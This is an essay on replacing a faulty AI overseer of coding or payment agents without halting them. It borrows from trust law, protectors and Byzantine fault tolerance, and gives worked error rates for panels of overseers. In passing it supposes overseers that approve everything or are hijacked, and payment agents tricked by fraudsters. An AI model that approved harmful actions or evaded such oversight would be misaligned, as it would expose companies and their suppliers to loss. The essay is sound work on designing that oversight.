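# Replacing a misbehaving AI overseer without stopping the system it supervises: what trustee succession and trust protectors can teach

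## The problem, and the parts of a trust

An AI overseer is an AI component that reviews another AI system's actions and can approve, block or report them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply one with their coding tools, because a coding agent takes far more actions in a day than its user can check. An overseer may start to approve actions it should block, block nearly everything, or come under an attacker's control, and then someone has to replace it. The system it reviews (the supervised system) is usually in the middle of a task at that point, and there may be good reasons not to halt it.

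Trust law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries. In a trust, one person holds and manages property for the benefit of others, often for decades. During that time the manager may die, lose their faculties, steal, or turn out to be bad at the job, but the property still needs looking after. So the law has rules about who takes over, who may dismiss the manager, and how the property gets to the successor. Whether those rules are a useful pattern for AI depends on how well the roles in a trust match those in AI oversight, and some match rather badly.

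### What an overseer does

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it may read files, edit some of them and run local commands. An action that would reach outside the sandbox goes to a separate agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect, and then approves or denies it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. 9,280 of them stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewing agent saw the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to carry on after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

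Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar check, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company prefers it to human approval. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, many of them probably by reflex. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing at risk, so an engineer guarding a live system would probably do better. Still, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts, which a busy deployment can produce in a few minutes.

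Some overseers only report what they find. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads OpenAI's internal coding sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people. Replacing such an overseer is fairly easy, since no action needs its approval and its successor can read the sessions it missed. Replacing an overseer that can block actions is harder, because once it is gone, every action it would have reviewed must either go ahead unreviewed or wait.

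### A company with payment agents

Suppose a company uses AI agents to match invoices, update suppliers' bank details and send money, and a single overseer reviews 10,000 of their actions a day. One in 1,000 would be harmful (ten a day), and 5 per cent are irreversible (500 a day). If harm is no more common among irreversible actions than among the rest, then 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 actions a day are both harmful and irreversible, or one every two days. The figure could be several times higher, up to all ten, because a fraudster who tricks a payment agent will want a transfer that can't be reversed.

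An overseer that performed as well as Anthropic's check did in the experiment would stop about nine of the ten harmful actions, while reviewers who performed like the paid testers would stop one or two.

These figures are invented but plausible. OpenAI's reviewing agent denied seven actions in 10,000, close to the ten assumed here, though a denied action was not necessarily harmful. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that an agent from the software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, or about 68 a day at an average of some $8,400 each. A person or a separate system had to approve their release. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) judged in April that adoption was still at an early stage. So 10,000 actions a day is a large deployment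 by present standards, even though one payment can take many actions.

### The cost of stopping

The obvious response to a bad overseer, halting the payment agents until a good one is ready, can disrupt payments both during the halt and after the restart. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments Settlements Outage* (2026) describes a comparable disruption, although no AI was involved. A security certificate expired, and nobody had installed the replacement, which was already eight months old. Files for payroll, bills and other everyday payments stopped moving for 6 hours and 49 minutes, and property settlements stopped for somewhat longer. After the restart, the backlog put the system under heavy load, a check for duplicates failed, and 126 duplicate property transactions blocked the ones behind them, which stopped property settlement again for almost three hours. The bank's alerts missed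 the first hour of this problem. At the end of the day, 526 batches of property settlements had not gone through, and some institutions spent more than two days reconciling their payment files.

In the payment example, a halt of 6 hours and 49 minutes would delay about 2,840 actions to keep out three harmful ones, assuming actions arrive evenly through the day. The company would then face a backlog, and agents may not know whether their last transfer went through before the halt and could send it again. In other deployments a halt does harm directly, for instance where the supervised system runs a plant's cooling or watches a network for intruders.

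A short halt in the work can cause little disruption if people have notice of it. On the same day in January, the Reserve Bank deliberately halted its main settlement system for 25 minutes to install the new certificate. It warned its members beforehand and extended the session to 17:00 so that the delayed settlements could complete. But a misbehaving overseer fails without warning, and nobody knows at the outset how long it will take to replace.

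A halt can also be partial. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, when the model that checks actions in Claude Code is overloaded, actions that need its approval are not approved automatically, but reads, searches and edits in the working directory continue. The payment agents could likewise keep matching invoices while the transfers wait.

### The parts of a trust

Suppose a woman puts a block of flats in trust for her grandchildren, with her brother to manage it. She is the settlor, who creates the trust and writes its terms. Her brother is the trustee, who holds and manages the property, and the grandchildren are the beneficiaries. If she also gives her solicitor the power to dismiss her brother and choose a replacement, the solicitor is a protector, a person who is not a trustee but has powers over trustees. The District of Columbia Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust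 Act of 2023* (2023) uses the term "trust director" for this role, while the Arizona Statutes use "trust protector" and list removing and appointing a trustee first among the powers a protector may have.

The brother owns the flats in the sense that his name is on the title, he signs the leases and the bank takes his instructions. But he has a fiduciary duty, which means he must use his powers loyally, for their intended purpose and for the grandchildren's benefit. English courts have enforced this duty strictly. *AI and trusteeship* (Brown, 2025) describes *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a landlord refused to renew a market lease for a child beneficiary and the trustee then took the lease for himself. The court made the trustee account for the profits, even though the landlord would not have granted the lease to the child.

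Holding the office of trustee is separate from owning the trust property. If the brother resigns on Monday and a successor takes office the same day, the land register still shows the brother's name, and the bank still accepts his signature until someone changes its records. The same distinction applies to an AI overseer. Its office is the setting in the company's software that sends actions to it for approval, and it holds a set of credentials, a queue of pending actions and a log of past decisions. If an engineer changes the setting but forgets the credentials, the dismissed overseer can still approve payments.

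Beneficiaries do more than receive money. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the classical requirement of identifiable beneficiaries was essentially a means of enforcement, because it ensured that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee.

### Matching the roles

| In a trust | In the payment example | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | The company, which sets up the overseer and writes its instructions | Loose: the company stays and can rewrite them |
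| Trustee | The overseer | Good for succession, loose for daily work |
| Trust property | The power to approve and block, with the credentials and records that go with it | Loose: mostly a power, where a trust has assets |
| Beneficiary | The company, its suppliers and its customers | Loose: the outsiders cannot see or challenge what the overseer does |
| Protector | Whoever can remove the overseer and appoint another | Good |

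The trustee's row needs the most care. For questions of succession, the overseer takes the trustee's place, and the protector's counterpart is the person or component with the power to dismiss the overseer. One could also call the payment agents the trustee and the overseer a kind of protector, because in the example the agents manage the property and the overseer only checks them. The law firm DarrowEverett describes the protector as an "officer appointed to oversee the trustee", which would also fit an AI overseer. But the firm adds that a protector may have no duty to act, and a trust can run for years with an idle protector. The overseer has to give an answer 10,000 times a day, and if it disappears, the work is in difficulty within minutes, which is much more like a trust losing its trustee.

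This puts one layer of supervision on top of another. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which is about human overseers, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate the layer where the task gets done from the layer that monitors it and intervenes. They divide the second layer into people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch performance over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual obligations. In the payment example, the overseer corrects outputs in real time, and the power to replace it belongs at a higher level.

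The overseer owns no money, but it can still fit the description of a fiduciary. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, takes four marks of a fiduciary relationship from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel: the service usually needs expertise, people entrust property *or power* to the fiduciary, doing so puts them at risk, and monitoring the fiduciary would be too burdensome for them. The overseer fits all four. A person who spent ten seconds checking each of a day's 10,000 actions would need almost 28 hours.

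The company fits the role of settlor less well. Murphy (2025), an American trusts lawyer, explains in the podcast *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* that a settlor traditionally cannot be the trustee, especially where the trust is meant to save tax or shield assets, and must at some point give up control. The company never does, because it can rewrite the overseer's instructions or switch it off whenever it likes. I think this means the company needs only an engineer to deal with a misbehaving overseer during office hours, but may still need rules of succession outside them.

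If the overseer fails at three in the morning, while the engineer is asleep, the system takes about 417 unsupervised actions an hour, about 21 of them irreversible. Like a dead settlor, the company cannot intervene during those hours, so what happens depends on what it wrote down beforehand.

Beneficiaries are another gap in the comparison. A supplier whose payment goes astray may have a claim against the company, but it has no access to the overseer's log and no standing to demand a new overseer. Crawford traces the beneficiary rule to the need for someone to watch the trustee, and here no one has that job unless the company assigns it. The table also leaves out that the brother's successor is another person, while an overseer's replacement may be another running instance of the same trained model.

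### Legal structures as patterns for AI

A growing literature draws on law for AI design. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, distinguish three uses of law: as a body of rules for AI systems to obey, as a set of methods for interpreting instructions, and as a "structural blueprint" for problems of trust and cooperation. One example of the blueprint is agency law, which limits the authority of someone who acts for another, sometimes requires the agent to check with that person, and determines when the agent may delegate to a sub-agent. Other examples are the fiduciary duty of loyalty, which would require an AI system to act strictly in its user's best interests, and shareholders' rights to information and control. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that such structures may only expose the weaknesses of current approaches.

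Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first" approach, which treats law more as a source of solutions AI systems can learn than as a way to police violations. For example, an assistant that books hotel rooms would learn from the law of agency not to pick the room that earns its developer a higher commission. This approach is mainly about how an AI system should behave. Replacing an overseer concerns the arrangement around the system, so it is closer to the blueprint that Kolt and colleagues have in mind, although they don't include trustee succession among their examples.

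Two existing proposals combine AI and protectors in actual trusts. Anselmo Reyes's chapter *Trust Law and AI* (2024) argues that AI should be able to act as an acceptable trustee of an express trust (one that a settlor sets up deliberately), and Brown reports that Reyes would have human protectors assist it. Murphy and a colleague, David Hirsch, suggest that an AI trained on the settlor's letters and opinions might itself serve as trust director or protector. Using trust rules to replace an overseer in a company's payment system goes a step further, but does not depend on whether either proposal would work.

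### Can AI hold the office at all?

Brown rejects the idea of an AI trustee. AI has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it to account for a breach of duty. Trustees cannot solve this by delegating to AI, because although the English Trustee Act 2000 lets them delegate certain functions to agents, the law assumes that those agents are legal persons who can bear responsibility. Brown also thinks that a trustee's duties require human judgment. Trustees who sell property must seek the best price, but *Buttle v Saunders* (1950) accepts that they may sometimes reasonably refuse a higher offer, perhaps because the bidder is in financial trouble. Brown expects software to accept the higher offer regardless. Brown would let AI keep records and do calculations, but leave decisions to people.

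This account of who may be a trustee is hard to fault under present law. Murphy, who is far keener on the idea, agrees that software cannot be a trustee in most American states, and proposes a company as trustee, with a human manager bound by its operating agreement to follow the AI's directions. But an AI overseer does not need to be a trustee. The payment company remains the legal person throughout, is responsible for what its systems do, and can adopt a rule about successors for its software just as it might for its night staff. Kolt and colleagues make the same point about their field in general, that using legal principles and methods to design AI does not necessarily require giving AI legal rights or personhood.

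This reply does not answer Brown's doubts about judgment, but those doubts bear on a different decision. They are reasons to keep certain approvals with people, perhaps those for the largest of the 500 irreversible actions, and they apply to the first overseer as much as to its replacement. Anthropic's experiment does not settle the matter, because spotting a plainly dangerous command is much easier than knowing when to turn down a higher bid.

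Trustees stay honest partly because they may have to pay for the losses they cause. In *Learoyd v Whitley* (1887), another of Brown's cases, the House of Lords held trustees liable for losses because they had not acted with ordinary prudence. A trustee cannot escape such a claim by leaving office. An AI overseer has no money to lose, so a rule that relies on fear of a lawsuit can only work on the company that installed it. Rules that transfer a power from one holder to the next can still work for software much as they do for people.

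## Co-trustees: several overseers in office at once

A settlor who fears losing a trustee can appoint several. Suppose the woman with the block of flats names her brother, her daughter and a bank as co-trustees, who hold the office together. If the brother dies, the other two, who already know the property, can sign a lease the next morning. The payment company could likewise have three AI overseers review every action its payment agents take, so that losing one overseer would not leave the agents unsupervised.

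Section 703 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000) sets out how co-trustees act together. The Code is a model law that American states can adopt and alter, and 36 states and jurisdictions had adopted some version of it by 2022, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*. Its rules on co-trustees are defaults, so a settlor can change them in the terms of the trust. According to the official comment, a settlor may appoint co-trustees to guard against one person's eccentricity or misconduct, to add a bank's skills to a relative's, or to give each branch of a family a seat. The safeguard is the main reason to have several AI overseers.

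### What section 703 requires

If the three trustees cannot agree, the Uniform Trust Code lets two of them decide. The older common-law rule required private trustees to be unanimous. David English (2002), who prepared the Code's drafts as its reporter, says in *The Uniform Trust Code (2000)* that the drafters chose majority decisions for efficiency, since getting everyone's consent takes time, particularly when one trustee is hard to reach.

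If one trustee leaves, the others may act for the trust. Under Section 704, nobody has to fill the vacancy while at least one trustee remains, so a trust that starts with three can lose two before anyone must find a successor.

A trustee who is temporarily away keeps the office, and a narrower rule applies. Every trustee must take part in the work unless illness, absence or another temporary obstacle prevents it, or the trustee has properly delegated the task. The others can act without the absent trustee only if the trust needs prompt action, for example to avoid damage to the property. If the daughter is abroad and a pipe bursts, the brother and the bank can call a plumber, but they should normally wait for her before selling the building. AI overseers would need a more exact rule. The company would have to specify how many seconds without a response count as absence. It would also have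 to specify which actions can wait, because an agent trying to make a payment would classify almost any payment as urgent.

The Code also limits what one trustee may leave to another. The bank can collect the rent alone, but if the settlor reasonably expected all three to decide on a sale together, the brother may not hand his part of that decision to the bank. The thinking is that she chose each of them for a reason. David English cites the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii, as a famous case in which unlimited delegation among co-trustees contributed to mismanagement. An AI overseer that can read the others' verdicts before giving its own may likewise leave the decision to them. The company can prevent this by hiding each overseer's verdict from the others until all three are in.

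Under the Code, a trustee who refuses to join in an action is generally not liable for it. The same is true of a trustee who tells a co-trustee of their objection in time and then signs because the majority insists. This protection does not cover a serious breach of trust, which can be one very harmful act or a series of smaller ones. Each trustee must take reasonable care to prevent a co-trustee's serious breach and to make the co-trustee put it right. English points out that this duty covers even tasks that the trustee has properly delegated to the co-trustee.

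With AI overseers, the company has to build in this monitoring. At a minimum, it needs a record of which overseer dissented on which action, and a person or component to read that record.

### The English rule

Trustees of English private trusts must usually act unanimously, while trustees of charitable trusts can decide by majority, according to Lexis+'s *Do administrative provisions cover majority trustee decisions?* Requiring unanimity stops a dishonest brother from selling the flats against the daughter's wishes, even if he has persuaded the bank, but it also lets him block any sale that she and the bank want.

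South African law has a similar rule, which IOL's *Trust-to-Trust* traces to ownership, because the trustees own the assets together and co-owners have to act together. In *Land and Agricultural Bank of South Africa v Parker* (2005), the court held that even if the trust deed allows majority decisions, all the trustees must take part in a decision that involves outsiders and sign the resolution. The payment company could accidentally create the same obstacle if its bank releases money only when all three overseers have signed. Each overseer would then have a veto, whatever the voting rule in the company's own software.

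### Joint title

Co-trustees normally own the trust property jointly, so the brother, the daughter and the bank together own all the flats, rather than a third each. When the brother dies, his ownership ends instead of passing to his heirs, and the daughter and the bank still own everything. The flats are never without an owner. Section 18 of the English *Trustee Act 1925* has a matching rule for powers. If several trustees hold a power jointly, the survivors can still use it, even if only one is left.

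Survivorship works this smoothly only when a trustee dies. If a court removes the brother instead, someone still has to correct the land register, just as an engineer has to revoke a dismissed overseer's credentials.

How hard that is depends on how the company issued them. If the three overseers share one signing key, the dismissed overseer still has it, and the engineer must give the other two a new key and make the payment system reject the old one. If each overseer has its own key and the payment system accepts any two signatures, the engineer can cancel the dismissed overseer's key while the other two keep approving payments, just as the flats always have an owner.

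### How much three overseers improve on one

The payment agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Suppose each overseer misses 5% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, and that the overseers make their errors independently. If an action needs two approvals out of three, a harmful one gets through when exactly two overseers miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

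So the majority misses about 0.7% of harmful actions and lets one through about every 14 days, while a single overseer would let one through every two days. The majority also blocks only three harmless actions a day, compared with about 100 for a single overseer.

The 5% error rate is optimistic. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, and three independent overseers with that error rate, deciding by majority vote, would miss 3.4%.

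The table shows what happens when one of the three goes bad, under a majority rule and under the English rule of unanimity.

| State of the panel | Two approvals needed: harmful actions let through | Two approvals needed: harmless actions blocked a day | All must approve: harmful actions let through | All must approve: harmless actions blocked a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work properly | One in 14 days | 3 | One in 800 days | 297 |
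| One approves everything | About one a day | 1 | One in 40 days | 199 |
| One blocks everything | One in 40 days | 199 | None | All 9,990 |
| The bad one is gone and two remain | One in 40 days | 199 | One in 40 days | 199 |

Under majority rule, a panel with one overseer that approves everything is worse than a single good overseer, because a harmful action gets through whenever either of the other two misses it. Removing the bad overseer helps immediately, even with no replacement ready. Harmful approvals fall from about one a day to one in 40 days, though about 200 more harmless actions are blocked. An overseer that blocks everything is less urgent to remove, since the panel performs exactly as it would with an empty seat. Under unanimity, it is more urgent to remove the overseer that blocks everything, because it can stop all the company's payments by itself.

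The wording of the majority rule also matters once a seat is empty. With three overseers, "an action needs two approvals" and "an action goes ahead unless two object" have the same effect. With two overseers, the second wording lets an action through if either approves it, and the panel would miss 9.75% of harmful actions, or about one a day. Trust law in effect uses the first, safer wording, because a majority of two trustees is both of them.

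These figures hold only if the overseers err independently. If all three miss the same actions, the majority misses 5%, the same as one overseer. Three instances of the same trained model may miss nearly the same actions.

### Deadlock, passivity and duplicated work

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws warns in its comment against appointing co-trustees without careful reflection. There is often confusion about who is responsible for what, it may be unclear who is accountable, and an even number of trustees can deadlock until a court intervenes. A court can also remove one or all of the trustees if their failure to cooperate is seriously harming the trust, even if none of them has committed a breach.

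In the payment example, the two overseers left after a removal would disagree about 199 times a day, too many for a court to settle. The company could send the disputed actions to a person, who would need about 33 minutes a day at ten seconds each. However, the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment showed that such quick checks may be of little use.

Another solution is to decide in advance what a tie means. One example comes from *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)* (Briggs and Richards, 2026), a Bermuda case decided on appeal to the Privy Council. The trustees of the family trusts in that case needed the protectors' consent for certain large decisions, and joint protectors had to be unanimous. If the protectors split, the trustees could go ahead, but only after consulting each protector and taking their views into account. This rule would be dangerous for payments,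 because one bad overseer could get a payment through by forcing a tie. A tie should probably block an irreversible payment but allow a reversible one.

Some deadlock is intended. The Bermudian Court of Appeal worried that protectors with a full veto would mean duplicated work at best and deadlock at worst. Briggs and Richards answered that a settlor who requires a second person's consent deliberately allows for deadlock so that this person can stop major transactions they think are wrong. The payment company makes the same trade-off when it requires more than one approval.

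Passivity is harder to notice than deadlock because the panel still makes decisions on time. If one of three overseers always adopts another's verdict, those two always form a majority. The panel then misses 5% of harmful actions, even though the log contains three votes on each.

The record of dissents can help here if readers look for an overseer that is often alone in approving actions. In the example, an overseer that approves everything would be alone in approving about ten times a day, and a properly working member of a good panel only once or twice. Counting all dissents is less useful, because an overseer that approves everything dissents less often than a good one, which wrongly blocks about 100 harmless actions a day and is usually alone in doing so.

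Duplicated work is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. Three overseers reviewing every action would do 30,000 reviews a day. If the company used all three only for the 500 irreversible actions and one for the rest, it would need 11,000.

### Machines that outvote a faulty machine

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) solves the related problem of keeping a computer service, such as a file system, working when some of the machines that run it misbehave. "Byzantine" means that a faulty machine may do anything, including sending different information to different machines. Every machine stores all the data and carries out the same requests in the same order, so the good machines always end up with identical data.

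Let *f* be the number of faulty machines that the service must survive, and *n* the total number of machines. The service has to proceed after *n* − *f* answers, because the faulty machines may stay silent. But the silent machines may be good ones on a slow connection, in which case all *f* faulty machines could be among those that answered. That leaves *n* − 2*f* good answers, which must outnumber the *f* faulty ones. So *n* must be greater than 3*f*, which means at least 3*f* + 1.

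The service therefore needs four machines to survive one faulty one. It proceeds after three answers, at least two of which come from good machines. With three machines it would have to proceed after two answers, and if one was true and the other false, it could not tell which was which. Machines that can only crash never give false answers, so fewer are needed. Liskov (2010) explains in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that 2*f* + 1 such machines can survive *f* crashes, so three can survive one.

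One machine acts as leader and gives each request a number, which fixes the order. A faulty leader might give two requests the same number, so a machine carries out a request only after 2*f* + 1 machines, including itself, have confirmed the request's number. With four machines, the threshold is three, and any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of those is good, and a good machine will not confirm two different requests under one number.

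### Replacing the leader

When a request arrives, each machine except the leader starts a timer. If the timer runs out before the machine has carried out the request, the machine stops accepting ordinary messages and calls for a change of leader, or "view change" in Castro and Liskov's terms. It attaches proof of the requests whose numbers the group has already settled. The machines lead in a fixed rotation, so they need no election. Once the next leader has calls from 2*f* + 1 machines, including itself, it sends these proofs to the others and proposes the settled requests again under their old numbers. Each machine keeps a record of the requests it has carried out, so it does not repeat them.

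New requests wait during the change, but nobody has to restart the service. If the next leader also fails, the machines move on to the one after it, waiting twice as long before they switch again. At most *f* leaders in a row can be faulty. One faulty machine can't keep forcing the others to replace a good leader, because a change needs calls from at least *f* + 1 machines.

Castro and Liskov built a file system this way, and it took only 3% longer than a standard one to complete a set of typical tasks. The software they tested did not yet include view changes, so the 3% does not include the time a replacement takes, but they proved that the full method works.

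### Agreeing on order and judging harm

In this design, non-faulty machines never differ for long on the result of a request. The service has to be deterministic, so the same request and data always produce the same result, and a machine that gives a different one must be faulty. But two good overseers can easily disagree about a payment to a new supplier, and that doesn't show that either needs replacing.

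The machines also do not check whether a request is a good idea. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that a faulty user of their file system can write garbage to a shared file, and they address this by controlling who has access. If a fraudster tricks a payment agent into sending money abroad, four machines running their method would agree that this was request number 5,001 and carry it out exactly once. A view change would not help, because the timers that trigger it detect only delay and would not catch an overseer that promptly approves everything.

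The record-keeping carries over. A company could use the method to store the queue of pending actions and the verdicts on them, so that neither depends on one overseer. If the leading overseer failed, the next in line would already have the same list, and no payment would go out twice. This would have helped in the Reserve Bank of Australia's outage, when duplicate transactions blocked property settlements after the restart.

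Having four overseers also helps with the verdicts themselves. Suppose the company requires approval from three of its four overseers, and one of the four approves everything. A harmful action then gets through only if at least two of the three good overseers miss it, which brings the rate back to 0.7%, again assuming independent errors. With three overseers and two required approvals, the same bad overseer would raise the rate to 9.75%.

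Unlike trust law, Castro and Liskov's method never expels a member. A leader that fails loses the lead but stays in the group, so if it is really broken, it still counts toward the *f* faulty machines the group can tolerate. They avoided expulsion because two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, excluded machines that seemed faulty, and an attacker who controlled one machine could slow down the good ones until the group excluded them.

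Taking the lead role away from a misbehaving overseer is not enough, because an overseer that approves everything does its damage by voting. The company has to be able to remove it, but the attack on Rampart and SecureRing is a reason not to let overseers expel each other, especially for being slow. Similarly, under the Uniform Trust Code, a co-trustee who suspects another can ask a court to remove them, but the court decides.

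## Vacancy: who acts in the gap and who fills it

Having co-trustees postpones the need for a successor, but all of them may eventually leave, and many settlors name only one trustee. If the brother is the sole trustee of the flats and dies, someone has to choose a new trustee, and pipes may burst in the meantime. The payment company is in the same position when its only overseer disappears. It needs a successor and a rule for handling actions that arrive before the successor is ready.

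### What counts as a vacancy

Section 704 of the Uniform Trust Code lists six events that leave a trustee's office vacant, and each has a rough counterpart in software.

| Event under Section 704 | Counterpart for an AI overseer |
|---|---|
| The named trustee rejects the office | The new overseer fails to start |
| Nobody can identify the named trustee, or there is no such person | The company's settings name a model that the provider has withdrawn |
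| The trustee resigns | The company retires the overseer on a planned date |
| The trustee is disqualified or removed | The overseer loses a required certification, or an engineer removes it |
| The trustee dies | The overseer crashes and will not restart |
| A court appoints a guardian or conservator for the trustee | An engineer takes over the overseer's decisions because it has become unreliable |

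A trustee can become disqualified without doing anything wrong. One example in the official comment by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws is a trust that moves to a place where its trustee has no right to act. A company could disqualify its AI overseer in the same way by moving its payment data to a country where the overseer's provider is not allowed to process it.

Misconduct does not by itself create a vacancy. A trustee who steals rent from the trust remains trustee until he resigns or a court removes him. Similarly, an AI overseer that approves everything is still in office.

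Resignation causes the least trouble, because the Code normally requires 30 days' notice to the main beneficiaries, the co-trustees and the settlor, if she is alive, which gives them time to find a successor. A company that retires an overseer on a planned date can likewise have its replacement running beforehand, so the difficult gaps come from crashes and sudden removals.

### Who chooses the successor

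A single remaining co-trustee can run the trust alone, but a single remaining overseer on a panel may not be able to act alone. If every action needs two approvals and only one overseer is left, no action can be approved. If the company then lowers the requirement to one approval, the error rate returns to that of a single overseer. So the company should refill the panel when it falls to two, well before trust law would require it.

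If no trustee is left, the Code gives priority to the successor the settlor named. If she named nobody, the qualified beneficiaries (roughly, those who can receive something now or are next in line) may unanimously appoint someone. If they don't, a court chooses, considering the settlor's probable intention, the proper running of the trust and the beneficiaries' wishes. The General Court of Massachusetts' *Section 704. Vacancy in trusteeship; appointment of successor* sets the same order in almost the same words. This order is only a fallback, and the official comment advises settlors to name successors and write their own procedure.

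In a payment system, only a successor named in advance can take over within seconds. The company can't get unanimous agreement from its suppliers and customers that quickly, and its nearest equivalent to a court, the engineer on call, may need half an hour to wake up, log in and understand what has happened. The company should therefore name a standby overseer, and probably a second in case the first fails to start. It must also install both beforehand, which is the step the Reserve Bank of Australia missed with its new certificate.

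Outsiders could still have a say before a vacancy occurs. Charitable trusts have a similar difficulty, since their beneficiaries may be the public at large. The Uniform Trust Code lets the charities named in the trust select a successor if the attorney general agrees, while the Maine Legislature's *§704. Vacancy in trusteeship; appointment of successor* requires the charities to agree unanimously and gives the attorney general no role. The payment company could ask its largest suppliers to approve its list of standby overseers once a year, when there is time to object.

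A court can also appoint an additional trustee or a "special fiduciary" whenever the trust needs one, even without a vacancy. For example, it might put someone in charge of urgent repairs while the family argues about a permanent trustee. The AI counterpart is a temporary overseer with a narrow task, such as reviewing only irreversible payments until the permanent replacement has passed its tests. Such an overseer is easier to find and test because it has only one task to do well.

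### The English order

Section 36 of the *Trustee Act 1925* sets out who chooses a replacement when a trustee has died, has been abroad for more than twelve months, wants to retire, refuses to act, or is unfit, incapable or under age. If the trust deed nominates someone to appoint new trustees, that person chooses. Otherwise the remaining trustees choose, and if the last trustee has died, that trustee's executors do. Whoever chooses need only make the appointment in writing.

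This order almost always produces someone who can appoint a new trustee, though a dead trustee's executors may know nothing about the trust. A company that rents its overseer may unknowingly have a similar arrangement if the provider automatically replaces a retired model with a newer one. The provider then chooses the successor, and the company may notice only when the rate of denials changes.

Section 36 also lets a retiring trustee help choose the replacement, but gives no such role to a trustee whom the others are replacing as unfit. The same distinction makes sense for AI. In a planned upgrade, the old overseer could help test candidates, for instance by comparing their verdicts with its own. An overseer replaced for misbehaviour should have no part in the choice.

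A new English trustee has full powers at once, even before the property is in their name. But if the payment system accepts only verdicts signed with a particular key, a new overseer cannot use its powers until it receives that key.

If the other routes are impracticable, section 41 of the *Trustee Act 1925* allows the court to appoint a trustee "although there is no existing trustee".

### A trust without a trustee

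Section 41 reflects an old maxim that a trust does not fail for want of a trustee. If the settlor's will names her brother as trustee and he has already died, the grandchildren do not lose the flats. Whoever holds the title, perhaps her executor, holds it for them, and the court can appoint a trustee. The maxim protects the grandchildren's rights, but it does not guarantee that anyone can sign a lease before then.

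WTLR's *Barclay v Smith* (2016) summarises an English case about such a gap. Under the trust deed, each trustee served for five years and then needed reappointment. Everyone overlooked this clause, so all the appointments ran out while the trustees carried on. The court held that they still owned the trust assets, still owed duties to the beneficiaries, and had to hand the assets to any successors. But they could no longer use the powers the deed gave to trustees. The trustee whose term had expired last could probably still take urgently necessary steps, probably including appointing new trustees. Nobody opposed the trustees' application, and the court reappointed them for another five years.

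An overseer's authority can also lapse unnoticed, for instance if the company's security policy requires approval every year and nobody asks for it. The overseer still has its credentials and log. By analogy with *Barclay*, it should keep the log safe for its successor but stop approving payments, and perhaps it could still call for a replacement.

The company must also decide what to do with the approvals the old overseer gave after its authority lapsed. In *Re the C Trust* (June 2019), Bermuda's Chief Justice Hargun appointed the company already running a trust as its sole trustee and let it continue on the basis that its earlier appointment had been valid. The court treated the trustees' previous actions as effective. Courts have good reason to do this, because undoing years of honest management would hurt the beneficiaries. The payment company could likewise let approvals of routine payments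 stand, but it should have the new overseer check the larger ones first, since nobody knows whether the old overseer was still working properly.

### Two answers to an empty supervisory office

The cases so far concern trustees, who run the trust. An overseer only checks the payment agents' work, and the agents can carry on without an overseer, so the closest legal comparison is a trust that has trustees but no protector.

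The X Trusts, the family trusts in the Bermuda case that Briggs and Richards decided, have a clause for when there is no protector. The trustees normally need the protectors' written consent to distribute capital or to deal in certain shares. During a vacancy, the deed applies as if it did not mention the protectors' consent or powers, so the trustees can act alone over property worth billions of pounds.

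*Rawcliffe v Steele*, an Isle of Man case from the 1990s that Briggs and Richards discuss, had the opposite result. The trustee needed the protector's consent to exercise several crucial powers, and the trust could not function without a protector. The appeal court held that it could appoint a protector just as it could appoint a trustee.

Engineers would call the X Trusts clause fail-open, because actions proceed unreviewed when the overseer is absent. The deed in *Rawcliffe* was fail-closed, because the actions had to stop. Failing closed can work for a trust, since land and shares are usually still there when the court decides, but a payment system has much less time.

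Fail-open is safer in the X Trusts than it would be for payments, partly because the trustees are professional companies whose own duties continue during a vacancy. The protectors' job also differs from an overseer's. The deed lets the trustees go ahead if joint protectors disagree, and Briggs and Richards took this as a sign that the protectors were there to judge whether a proposal was a good idea. If their job had been to check that it was lawful, it would make little sense to let the trustees proceed when one protector thought it was not. An overseer that looks for fraud is closer to a check on lawfulness, so the same reasoning counts against letting payments through without it.

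The X Trusts clause also gives the trustees a reason to delay appointing protectors, because they hold the default power to appoint them but are freer while there are none. Their fiduciary duty should stop them from acting on this incentive. The payment company can't rely on its agents to have such a duty, so it should not let them decide when the overseer's replacement starts.

### Thirty minutes without an overseer

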